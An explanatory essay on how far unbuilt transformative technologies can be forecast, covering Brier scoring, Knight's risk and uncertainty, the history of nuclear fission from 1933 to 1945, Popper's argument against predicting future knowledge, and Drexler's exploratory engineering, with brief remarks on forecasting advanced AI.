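# How far transformative technology can be forecast from present knowledge

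## What can a forecast of an unbuilt technology claim, and on what grounds?

Technology forecasting means trying to work out something definite about a device or technique before anyone has built it. Firms and governments routinely forecast modest improvements to things they already have. Forecasting is harder, and matters more, for a transformative technology, one whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. People once expected nuclear energy to have such effects, and many now expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to have them.

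A forecast of an unbuilt technology can make four different claims: that the technology is possible, that it will arrive by some date, that it will take a certain form (the materials, the mechanism, the size), and that it will behave and affect society in certain ways. Treating these claims as one causes a good deal of confusion, because some can be right while others are wrong. A forecaster may know that a technology is possible without knowing when it will arrive, or may be right about its effects but badly wrong about how much of it is needed.

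The grounds for such claims are also of four kinds. Physical law bears mainly on possibility, because a calculation from established law holds no matter who builds the technology or when. Measured trends bear mainly on timing. Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured rate of change will continue. Human judgement, the estimate of someone who knows the field, can support every kind of claim, and forecasters rely on it most where the other grounds are lacking. People also use theories of how agents behave, such as economics and game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), to forecast what firms, states or perhaps machines would do. Karl Popper argued that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. His argument applies to all such forecasts, but most directly to claims about form, because the form is often what remains to be discovered.

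### Marking a probability

A judgement is easiest to check when it is stated as a number. Early in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said 10 percent, and Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote. The story appears in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book about AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

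The usual way of marking such numbers comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), squaring it, and averaging over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, xᵢ is the outcome and n is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores ran from 0 to 2. The version now common for yes-or-no questions counts only the error for the event and runs from 0 to 1.

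Suppose a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance to a new battery going on sale this year, 70 percent to a rocket reaching orbit and 20 percent to a reactor opening. The battery goes on sale, the rocket fails and the reactor stays shut. Counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04. The forecaster's score is their average, 0.18, and lower is better. Someone who had said 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25. Someone who had rounded the same forecasts to certainties (100, 100 and 0 percent) would have scored 0.33, because the squared gap for the rocket would have been 1.

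So forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a person believes that an event has probability p but states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when q equals p. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

Calibration, a related but narrower matter, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance at 80 percent or more, so the forecaster was overconfident at that end of the scale. Good calibration is not enough by itself. In a smaller set of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Saying 30 percent on each occasion would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone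 decide when to carry an umbrella. On Brier's scale, where lower scores are better, that policy scored 0.42, against 0.19 for the forecasts actually made.

### Risk, uncertainty and what nobody has thought of

These calculations need a series of forecasts with known outcomes, but an unbuilt technology offers only one outcome, possibly decades away. A generation before Brier, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" when people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, and "uncertainty" when they do not, generally because the situation is too close to unique for any group to exist. His examples of risk include the roll of a die, whose odds anyone can calculate, and a building fire, whose odds an insurer has to tabulate from past cases. Similarly, a champagne producer knows roughly what share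 of the bottles will burst and treats the loss as a business cost. Nobody could have compiled a similar record for the first atomic bomb, because there were no earlier ones to count.

A probability for a unique event may still have meaning, and Knight thought it did. He observed that a person facing a single case expresses an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, then feels about it as they would about any other odds. He also noticed that one person's judgements can be grouped even when the events cannot be, though he thought this worked only within narrow limits. A calibration record is roughly such a grouping. It measures the forecaster and does not make the event any less unique. Whether skill measured on next month's rain or next year's elections carries over to forecasting a machine thirty years away is an empirical question that the score cannot settle.

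Knight's categories of risk and uncertainty both apply to events that somebody has at least thought of. He also mentioned events so revolutionary, and so unexpected by anyone, that failing to foresee them can hardly be called an error of judgement. The terms now used for these became famous at a press conference on 12 February 2002, when a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, about evidence that Iraq would supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. His reply, transcribed in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), distinguished "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns". A known unknown is a question whose answer is missing, and a forecaster can assign probabilities to the possible answers. An unknown unknown is a possibility the forecaster has not thought of and so cannot give a probability of its own, though a forecast can leave room for such possibilities.

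### Nuclear energy, 1933 to 1945

All of these situations arose within twelve years in the history of nuclear energy, and the documents show who could have justified which claim, and when.

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told the British Association in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine", according to *The Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History. The remark, often cited as a great scientist's blunder, was reasonable in context. Physicists at the time broke up nuclei by firing accelerated protons at them, and Rutherford's point, as *Anniversary* from the American Nuclear Society (ANS) explains, was that accelerating the protons took substantially more energy than the broken nuclei gave back. He also knew that the nucleus held energy, and Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*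 describes him as fearing that it might be unleashed before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. The physics justified a claim that this process would never yield power, but not a claim that no process would. The account of his address in the journal *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), includes both the moonshine remark and a forecast that the neutron, a particle discovered only the year before, would prove a very powerful tool of research.

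The next day, by his own later recollection, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was waiting at a London traffic light when he thought of a use for it. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it. If some element emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard's words, in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, are "if we could find an element", and he added that he did not see how one would go about finding it. What he could justify in 1933 was therefore a conditional claim of possibility. He had no date, and the form was mostly wrong: the worked examples in his patent of 1934 used beryllium and carbon, and needed a bound pair of neutrons that no one had observed. (H. G. Wells, in a novel of 1914, had named 1933 as the year in which someone would solve the problem of releasing atomic energy. This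 was a coincidence, and nobody would call it knowledge.)

The missing element was uranium. Fermi's group in Rome bombarded it with neutrons in 1934 and split it without knowing, taking some of the products for new elements heavier than uranium. Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, recalled that physicists had considered much lighter products and had always rejected them "for physical reasons". The theory of the day made it look all but impossible for large charged pieces to escape from a nucleus. This is a problem for anyone who treats physical law as safe ground for a forecast, because physicists had applied sound law to a faulty picture of the nucleus. For four years fission was an unknown unknown for practically everyone, and the best-informed people had a respectable argument against something that was already happening in their own experiments.

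In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, among the products of bombarding uranium with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result. A heavy nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid, and its electric charge offsets most of the surface tension that holds it together, so a captured neutron can set it moving violently enough to divide. They calculated from the repulsion between the halves that each division should release about 200 million electronvolts, and the difference in mass between uranium and the lighter elements gave about the same figure. Any competent physicist could then justify the claim that splitting uranium nuclei release energy on this scale. A chain reaction also required each splitting nucleus to emit enough neutrons, and the American Physical Society's *December 1938* notes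 that scientists quickly saw this. Szilard, who had nearly given up hope of a chain reaction, wrote to the financier Lewis Strauss on 25 January 1939 that the discovery might lead to large-scale energy production and "unfortunately also perhaps to atomic bombs" (letter reproduced in the Nuclear Museum's *Nuclear Fission*, 2014). Fermi's estimate of a 10 percent chance of a chain reaction dates from the same period. It earns a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible, but one question cannot show whether Fermi was badly calibrated or merely unlucky.

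By the summer of 1939, experiments in France and America had narrowed the question. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* of 2 August, Einstein and Szilard (1939) told President Roosevelt that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was almost certainly achievable "in the immediate future". The first such reaction came on 2 December 1942. They called bombs conceivable but "much less certain", and imagined one carried into a port by boat, since it might be too heavy for an aircraft. They gave no date for a bomb. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Szilard could not have written that the first test was six years away, though that would have been useful.

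Claims about the form of an atomic bomb became defensible in March 1940, when two refugees at the University of Birmingham wrote the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. Frisch and Peierls (1940) concluded that a lump of pure uranium-235, a rare light isotope, would explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of dynamite if it was above a certain critical size. They also concluded that the bomb could be kept safe as two smaller pieces and set off by bringing them together, which is how the Hiroshima bomb worked. They put the critical size at about a pound. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives their estimate as 600 grams and the modern value as about 46 kilograms, so their estimate was too low by a factor of more than seventy.

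That error undermined the forecast's timing but not its design. A bomb was also still possible, because people can assemble a critical mass of 46 kilograms. Frisch and Peierls had supposed that separating enough uranium-235 might take several months in the most favourable circumstances. To their credit, they had named the critical size as their one uncertainty and said that separating a small sample would settle it.

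Frisch and Peierls also forecast the bomb's effects. The explosion would destroy the centre of a large city, and radioactive material would drift downwind and kill civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". The predictions of blast and fallout rest on physics, but their claim that the most effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one rests on a theory of how governments behave.

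Defensible dates came last. In July 1941, a British committee that took up the Frisch-Peierls memorandum concluded that a bomb was feasible and that Britain could make one by the end of 1943. By their own account in Nuclear Museum's *MAUD report*, the members had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but they now had a design, a quantity of material (25 pounds) and recommendations for the plant. That November, an American committee wrote less precisely in its report for the National Academy of Sciences (1941) that fission weapons might dominate war within a few years. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, about a year and a half after the British date, even though the British committee had already known roughly what had to be built.

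### A machine of unknown design

The bomb was an easy case in one respect. Only people would make choices, so the bomb's behaviour followed from physics once Frisch and Peierls had a design. Forecasters could reason about the human choices from governments' long record of conduct.

Advanced AI, meaning systems that would surpass people at most intellectual work, differs on this point because the machine itself may do the choosing. What it would choose depends on how people design and train it, which nobody yet knows for such systems. Physical law limits how much a computer can calculate, but not the ends that the calculation serves. Trends in capability show what systems can do, but not what they will do. Expert judgement has no record of outcomes on this question, so the question remains one of uncertainty in Knight's sense. The remaining ground for a forecast is a theory of agents, which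 would have to hold for a machine that no one can yet describe.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, yet they write that "we know" it to be lethally dangerous. They claim to know its effects without knowing the details of its design, whereas Frisch and Peierls had a design for an atomic bomb before they described what it would do. Forecasting effects before knowing the design is unusual but not illogical. Thermodynamics, for example, sets a limit on the efficiency of heat engines that no one has designed. A theory of agents could do something similar for AI if it were true of at least every design that people are likely to build, but it would need to be established before there was a smarter-than-human AI to test it on. The AI systems of 2026 can partly serve as tests, though their successors may not share their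 design.

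## Is it logically impossible to predict future knowledge?

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper wrote that he had refuted historicism, the view that history follows laws or patterns that social scientists can use to predict its course. Marx's forecast that capitalism would give way to socialism is an example of such a prediction. Popper had opposed historicism since the 1930s, but *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as saying that his earlier arguments had shown only that it was a poor method. He thought his new argument showed that such prediction is impossible "for strictly logical reasons". If he was right, the problem also affects technology forecasting, because predicting a technology that hasn't been built usually means predicting what people will come to know.

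The core of the argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by scientific or other rational means, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper concluded that there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics, and that historicists are therefore attempting the impossible.

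The premise about history is hard to dispute. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates it with Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus relied on the science of his day and could not have allowed for what people later learned about producing food. McDonough also discusses Marx, who added to the knowledge that could defeat his forecast by publishing it. Capitalists could read Marx, learn where their system was weak and change their practices to prevent the revolution.

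The argument therefore rests almost entirely on the premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper defended this premise briefly, arguing that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". For example, if someone in 1957 had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

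Popper ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. He accepted that economists and others can test their theories by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. McDonough's example is a forecast that precisely specified tax cuts will, barring catastrophes, give the American economy 2 to 3 percent growth over the next year. Such conditional predictions are enough for philosophers such as Rosenberg, who argue that additions to scientific knowledge must pass tests of prediction (*Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, 1993). Popper's position also allows for Szilard's idea in 1933 that a chain reaction would follow if someone found the right element.

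However, the qualification "barring catastrophes" can make a forecast empty if it is read too broadly. *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995) notes that sciences outside physics normally make such exceptions. It cites the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that a meteor that wiped out society would not count against a theory of how societies normally develop. That exception is fair, but if a forecaster may also make an exception for any new discovery, the forecast no longer rules anything out.

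### Is the premise true only by definition?

Popper's critics have doubted that logic alone can prove this much. Peter Urbach asked in 1978 whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid, and Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives a simple objection. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and do not know now, then by definition nobody has any of it now. But this definition does not show that people will ever learn anything that nobody foresaw. Similarly, suppose a professor tells a class that they will not know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such question.

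Mises Wire nevertheless expects that they will, because the past is full of discoveries that nobody anticipated. That is a good reason to accept Popper's premise, but the support is only inductive. The premise is also slightly awkward, because Popper's conclusion that the future is unpredictable assumes that knowledge will keep growing and keep mattering, which is itself a very general forecast about the course of history.

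### Can a predictor predict itself?

Popper knew that his brief defence was not a proof. He offered one in *The Open Universe*, which he did not publish until 1982. The proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

Suppose a machine has every law it needs, and at noon someone asks it to predict its state at one o'clock. That state depends on everything the machine does in the meantime, including its work on the prediction. The machine must describe its starting state, which takes time, and then follow each step of its own working, which takes at least as long as the steps themselves. It therefore cannot finish the prediction before one o'clock. Popper applied the same reasoning to groups of predictors that exchange results, and therefore to whole societies.

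He also considered whether someone could avoid the problem by predicting only the shapes of the letters that a physicist will one day write down, without understanding the theory. But anyone who could predict the letters could write them down today, and the theory would then exist today.

The proof rules out only complete self-prediction, so a predictor can still know a good deal about a result without having the result. A person about to multiply 48,216 by 7,394 can tell before starting that the answer will have nine digits and end in 4. Popper acknowledged this limit, writing that he had shown only that complete prediction from within the world is impossible. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), which also discusses objections by Anthony O'Hear, describes Popper's result in the same way.

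Even this limited proof has critics. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) examines the three arguments in Popper's earlier version, from 1950. Two depend on limits to what a machine can record about itself, so they do not apply to an idealised machine without such limits. The third uses Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper inferred that a machine cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build the machine to print an error message whenever it met such a question, and that anyone could predict that message.

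They prefer a different argument, which they call the paradox of predictability. One system has to write down, by a set time, whether a second system will choose 0 or 1. The second system sees the prediction and always chooses the opposite, so the prediction is wrong however much the first system knows and however fast it calculates. The argument doesn't depend on free will, since the second system could be a simple computer program.

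Yet the predictor may know what will happen. If it is going to write 0 by default, it can work out that the other system will choose 1, but if it wrote 1, the other system would choose 0. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) concludes that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict something while acting in a way that makes the prediction false. This seems the right lesson for forecasting, because a prediction kept in a sealed envelope would avoid the problem. Published forecasts still face it because their readers can respond to them, as Marx's could. Readers can also help a forecast come true. The letter in which Einstein and Szilard told Roosevelt that atomic bombs were conceivable helped to start the work that produced them.

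### The view from outside

None of this applies to an observer outside the system. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish embedded predictability, prediction by part of the universe, from external predictability, prediction by an observer outside it. In a universe where each state fixes the next, an external observer with perfect information could predict every future discovery. Popper agreed that his proof left open such prediction, "perhaps by the Deity".

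A mathematics teacher can often predict what a class will have worked out by Friday, because the teacher already knows it. Popper's proof therefore does not apply to knowledge that is new to one person but already known to another. When the knowledge is new to everyone, all human forecasters belong to the society whose knowledge is growing. A forecaster could still observe a single inventor from outside, and logic does not rule out accurately predicting what that inventor will discover. But the forecaster would need to know most of what the inventor knows and think it through faster, and would then probably make the invention first.

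### MacIntyre's wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with an example taken from Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. According to *Secular Stories Part 3* in The North American Anglican, this is one of four sources of unpredictability that MacIntyre used to attack the authority of social scientists and managers.

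MacIntyre confined the argument to radically new concepts. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines before any existed, but MacIntyre did not count them as radically new, because anyone who has the ideas of a bird and a machine can combine them. He added that Verne had merely foretold the flying machine, whereas the argument concerns predictions that rest on rational grounds.

MacIntyre gives examples of the radically new, such as quantum mechanics and Greek tragedy, but no test for recognising it. In hindsight, many inventions look like combinations of old ideas, and one could say the same of the wheel, which is not so far from a log used as a roller. The wheel example also depends on how the forecaster describes the invention. He could have said that within ten years somebody would find a way to drag a carcass home with a fraction of the effort, and he would in effect have predicted the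 wheel without inventing it. People did something similar at the beginning of the twentieth century when, as Mises Wire mentions, they predicted television without understanding how to make a set.

MacIntyre also argued from mathematics, but his conclusion does not follow. He claimed that a program that could pick out some of the unproved statements in a branch of mathematics that mathematicians will prove within ten years would need a general procedure for telling which statements are provable, and the logician Alonzo Church had shown that no such procedure exists. Church's theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every statement, whereas MacIntyre's program has to identify only some. The program might find the proofs itself, in which case they are no longer future knowledge. Or it might use the history of the field and the people working on it to estimate which statements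 will be proved, as a well-informed mathematician would, and Church's theorem does not rule out such estimates.

MacIntyre said he could make no sense of the suggestion that some genius might make the unpredictable predictable, but he did not claim to have proved that it must remain unpredictable. He also listed regularities that people can rely on, including that putting more qualified scientists to work on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. This is a prediction about how fast knowledge will grow, and a person can make it without any idea of what the scientists will find.

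### Prediction, prophecy and probability

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than either of them. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he uses "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from a good explanation, and "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can know yet. (The historian Peter Turchin, quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by contrast treats any unconditional statement about the future as prophecy.) Deutsch argues that attaching a probability to a prophecy does not make it legitimate. A person playing Russian roulette does not know whether the gun will fire, but the rules of the game fix the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Deutsch contrasts this with the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation had a 50 percent chance of surviving the twenty-first century. The fate of civilisation depends on knowledge that people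 have yet to create, so nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone say how likely each one is.

This is close to what Knight called uncertainty, although Knight thought an opinion about a single case could still be meaningful. Deutsch is right that nobody can calculate the odds of a discovery the way they can calculate the odds in roulette. But the possible outcomes may not be unknown in a way that matters. Either a fusion plant will be selling electricity by 2030 or none will, and these two outcomes cover every case, including those that involve physics nobody has thought of. Usable probabilities also do not always require an explanation of the mechanism. Knight's fire insurer uses a table of past fires without knowing why any particular building burns. Deutsch could answer that past fires are a guide to future ones only if something explains why the rate should hold. For a technology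 unlike any before it, that is a strong reason to doubt such probabilities, but not to call them meaningless.

Another difficulty with Deutsch's rule is that anyone following it must first judge where new knowledge will matter, and that judgment is itself a forecast. An example from *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* (Ćirković and Walker, 2021) shows how hard the judgment is. Astronomers expect Halley's Comet to make its next closest approach to the Sun on 28 July 2061. Their methods are at least as good as those used in 1945 to forecast the 1986 approach, which was then equally far off. But Ćirković and Walker argue that people should be less confident about 2061, because by then many governments and companies may be able to push a comet off its course. If every forecast that new knowledge could affect were prophecy, the 2061 date would be prophecy too. Yet the chance that anyone will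 divert the comet is surely small, and it would be strange to forbid astronomers to say so.

Ćirković and Walker's own conclusion is weaker and easier to defend. They argue that the world as a whole is likely to become less predictable, because human intentions affect more of it as technology advances, and the social sciences have a worse record of prediction than the natural sciences. This is an argument from experience, and it makes predictability a matter of degree.

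Ćirković and Walker use climate change to show what happens when forecasters decline to give probabilities. Most of the uncertainty in forecasts of warming by 2100 comes from the policies and technologies that people will adopt, and relatively little from the physics. Climate scientists therefore describe five possible paths for society and forecast the warming on each, without saying how likely each path is. Popper would not have objected to these forecasts, because they are conditional. But a government needs some idea of the odds to decide how much to spend. They point out that if each of the five paths had only a 1 percent chance of being accurate, there would be a 95 percent chance that none of them was.

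### Betting on a discovery

An online dispute over longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future, tested Deutsch's position in practice. The opening essay used the example of Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody was better placed than Wiles to judge his chances, yet on the morning of 19 September 1994 he was almost resigned to failure when he suddenly saw how to repair his proof. The essay concluded that nobody can know even approximately how far away a discovery is, including artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

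One critic replied by offering the author a bet on whether a commercially viable fusion plant would exist by 2030. The author could bet either way and would win about a hundred times the stake if right. Let p be the author's probability that the plant will exist. For each pound staked, a bet on "yes" is worth 100p − (1 − p) on average, and a bet on "no" is worth 100(1 − p) − p. These are equal only when p is one half. The critic argued that anyone who prefers one side has some view of how likely the plant is, and that anyone with no preference is giving it a probability of one half.

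One writer was willing to bet and leaned towards "yes", but denied that this leaning was evidence about the state of the science. In the writer's view, many hours of research would change only the feeling, and a probability would measure that feeling.

This answer is right that a probability directly expresses someone's feelings, but so does a weather forecaster's 70 percent. If the feelings are well calibrated, they carry information about the world, and if they are not, the author is right. Only a record of forecasts can show whether they are calibrated. Wiles's morning is not enough, because even perfectly calibrated people will sometimes give a low probability to something that then happens. Besides, as another participant observed, Wiles did not give up.

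Other critics cited successful forecasts, such as Dmitri Mendeleev's prediction of undiscovered chemical elements. The author replied that the true discovery was the periodic pattern, which Mendeleev already had, and that the new elements merely conformed to it. Similarly, the author argued, Szilard could foresee nuclear weapons because he knew of the relevant discoveries, and the rest was largely engineering. The author admitted that such replies might look like moving the goalposts. They do, because if every successful forecast proves that the real discovery had already taken place, no forecast could ever count against the thesis. The reply also fits Szilard's case badly, since he thought of the chain reaction five years before the discovery of fission.

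### Knowing the result without the moves

Yudkowsky has often used a chess example that helps show what people can predict without knowing a future discovery. If an ordinary club player faces the former world champion Garry Kasparov, a spectator can be almost certain that Kasparov will win without knowing what his tenth move will be. A spectator who could predict all of Kasparov's moves could play as well as he does. MacIntyre's point about the wheel therefore holds for the moves, since anyone who can state them in advance has already found them, but it does not hold for the result.

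MacIntyre made a similar point with a chess example. He imagined identical twins who always make the same move in the same endgame. One of them, hesitating between knight and bishop, hears that his brother faced the same position yesterday. He can now predict that he will make the same move as his brother, but not that he will move the knight. MacIntyre was defending the view that people cannot predict their own undecided actions, and he limited it to predictions under the descriptions they are deciding between. The same qualification applies to discoveries. A person can predict what a discovery will do or roughly when it will come, but cannot predict it under the description that would amount to making it.

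Looser predictions are easier to get right but can be worthless. *Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* gives the example of a co-author who told a class that he could correctly predict a hundred coin tosses in a row, and did so by predicting each time that the coin would land on heads or tails. "Kasparov will win" is much more informative, and it is reliable for reasons that have little to do with logic. The rules of chess allow only a few results, everyone knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve, and he has a long record against strong opponents. A spectator could not say much about the result if an unknown player with unknown aims sat down to a game whose rules were still changing. Forecasters of new technologies are usually somewhere between these two cases.

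### What the argument rules out

The argument is strongest against claims about form, one of the four kinds of claim about an unbuilt technology. Nobody can describe a design made up of ideas that no one has had. Nobody could have described the uranium bomb in 1933, but Frisch and Peierls could in 1940 because physicists had the necessary ideas by then.

The argument is compatible with claims that a technology is possible, if they rest on ideas people already have, and with conditional claims like Szilard's. It rules out only demonstrations that depend on a discovery no one has made yet.

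No one can derive the date of a future discovery the way astronomers derive the date of an eclipse. The argument does not rule out assigning a probability to a given date, or estimating the date from how many people are working on the problem, but it gives no reason to trust such forecasts.

Whether an effect can be forecast depends on what it follows from. If a new power source is very cheap, a forecaster can say something about the price of electricity without knowing how the source works. But the argument does rule out a grounded forecast of effects that depend on the undiscovered details, or on what people will later learn to do in response, which is where Malthus went wrong. The same applies to the behaviour of a machine of unknown design, unless a general theory of agents covers it.

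## What can physical law show about a technology before it can be built?

Popper's argument allows forecasts that follow from known laws. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed a method for making such forecasts, which he called exploratory engineering. It uses known physical law to show what a device could do before anyone can build it. *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing* (McCray, 2015) recounts how Drexler came to the term through his designs for solar sails, thin metal films that sunlight would push through space.

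Exploratory design resembles the first stage of ordinary engineering, in which a designer chooses the main parts and estimates how they will perform. But instead of going on to make the product, an exploratory designer only wants to know whether it would work if somebody had the tools to make it.

Since nobody can test the device, the designer has to allow wide safety margins. If the strength of a part is uncertain by a factor of three, the design must still work when the part has a third of its estimated strength. Later engineers would probably build a better machine, but the argument only needs to show that a machine at least this good is possible. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) describes the method as a way to find lower bounds on future capabilities.

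Reasoning from physical law does not forecast what people will build, or when. Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler* quotes Drexler contrasting "the timeless implications of known physical law" with the time-dependent consequences of human actions. Physical law can also set upper bounds on what a given kind of device can do.

### A rocket on paper

In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published a study of space travel by rocket, which Drexler takes as a model for his method. Its central equation is:

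Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with full tanks and m₁ is its mass with empty ones. The equation follows from conservation of momentum. Each kilogram of exhaust thrown backwards pushes the rocket forwards, and it adds more speed when the rocket is lighter.

A rocket needs a Δv of about 9.4 km/s to reach a low orbit, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. A good engine burning hydrogen and oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so the rocket's mass at launch must be e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times its mass after the propellant is burned. Propellant therefore makes up 88 percent of the launch mass, which leaves 12 percent for the tanks, engines and cargo. With an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, the launch mass would have to be about 23 times the final mass.

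In 1903, a chemist could have worked out the maximum exhaust speed of a rocket that burns hydrogen in oxygen. The reaction releases about 13.4 million joules per kilogram of steam. If all that energy went into the steam's motion, the steam would leave at about 5.2 km/s, so a real engine's exhaust has to be somewhat slower.

Whether 12 percent is enough depends on the materials. Suppose that tanks and engines make up 12 percent of the mass of a fuelled stage, not counting what it carries. A single-stage rocket would then just fail to reach orbit, even without cargo. But if two stages each supply half of the Δv and the rocket drops the first when it is empty, about 6.5 percent of the launch mass can be cargo. This is a small example of exploratory engineering, because the designer assumes mediocre materials and finds a design that works with them. In the passage that Futurismic quotes, Drexler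 says that engineers of the early twentieth century could not yet build large aerospace vehicles, but they understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of aluminium structures. Those who studied the matter were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

The first satellite reached orbit in 1957, 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper. Nobody could have used the equation to predict that date, or that the launcher would be a converted nuclear missile. The equation also applies only to craft that carry their own propellant, so it sets no mass ratio for a solar sail.

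### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer derived a lower bound on the energy a computer must use when it erases information. A memory cell holding one unknown bit can be in either of two states. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one, which lowers the entropy of the cell by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell loses. At temperature T, this means that the computer gives off heat of at least:

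E = kT ln 2

At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer running on one watt could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second. The limit applies whether the computer is made of transistors, gears or something nobody has invented, which makes it a rare example of firm knowledge about machines of unknown design.

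Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle carry out any calculation without erasing information along the way. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has published a list of claims from Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992). They include switches that would each give off less than 10⁻²¹ joules, about a third of Landauer's minimum. This does not break the second law, because a switch can change state without erasing anything. The list also includes computers performing 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt, which would use 10⁻¹⁶ joules per instruction, roughly 35,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit.

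The limit also does not show how many erasures a task requires, which depends on the program. A better algorithm can make the same hardware far more useful without bringing it closer to the limit. The limit shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how fast engineers will use that room or whether they will find it worth the expense.

### Drexler, Smalley and molecular manufacturing

*Nanosystems* is Drexler's most ambitious use of exploratory engineering. It describes desktop factories that would build large objects with every atom in its intended place. Conveyors would carry reactive molecules to tiny positioning devices, which would bring them together so that they bonded only at a chosen spot. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules drift about in a liquid until they collide.

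Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) notes that if parts one nanometre apart move at 10 centimetres per second, 100 million of them pass a given point every second. *Nanosystems* also claims that such factories could double their productive capital in less than 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. At that rate, with enough energy and materials, one factory could become about 400 in a day. Drexler therefore expected the technology to be transformative.

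Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought molecular assemblers were impossible. He argued in 2001 that a machine placing atoms one at a time would need several "fingers" to control them all. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied in an open letter, which begins the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced by Baum (2003). He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers and that his devices would move whole molecules, whose atoms are already held in place by their bonds.

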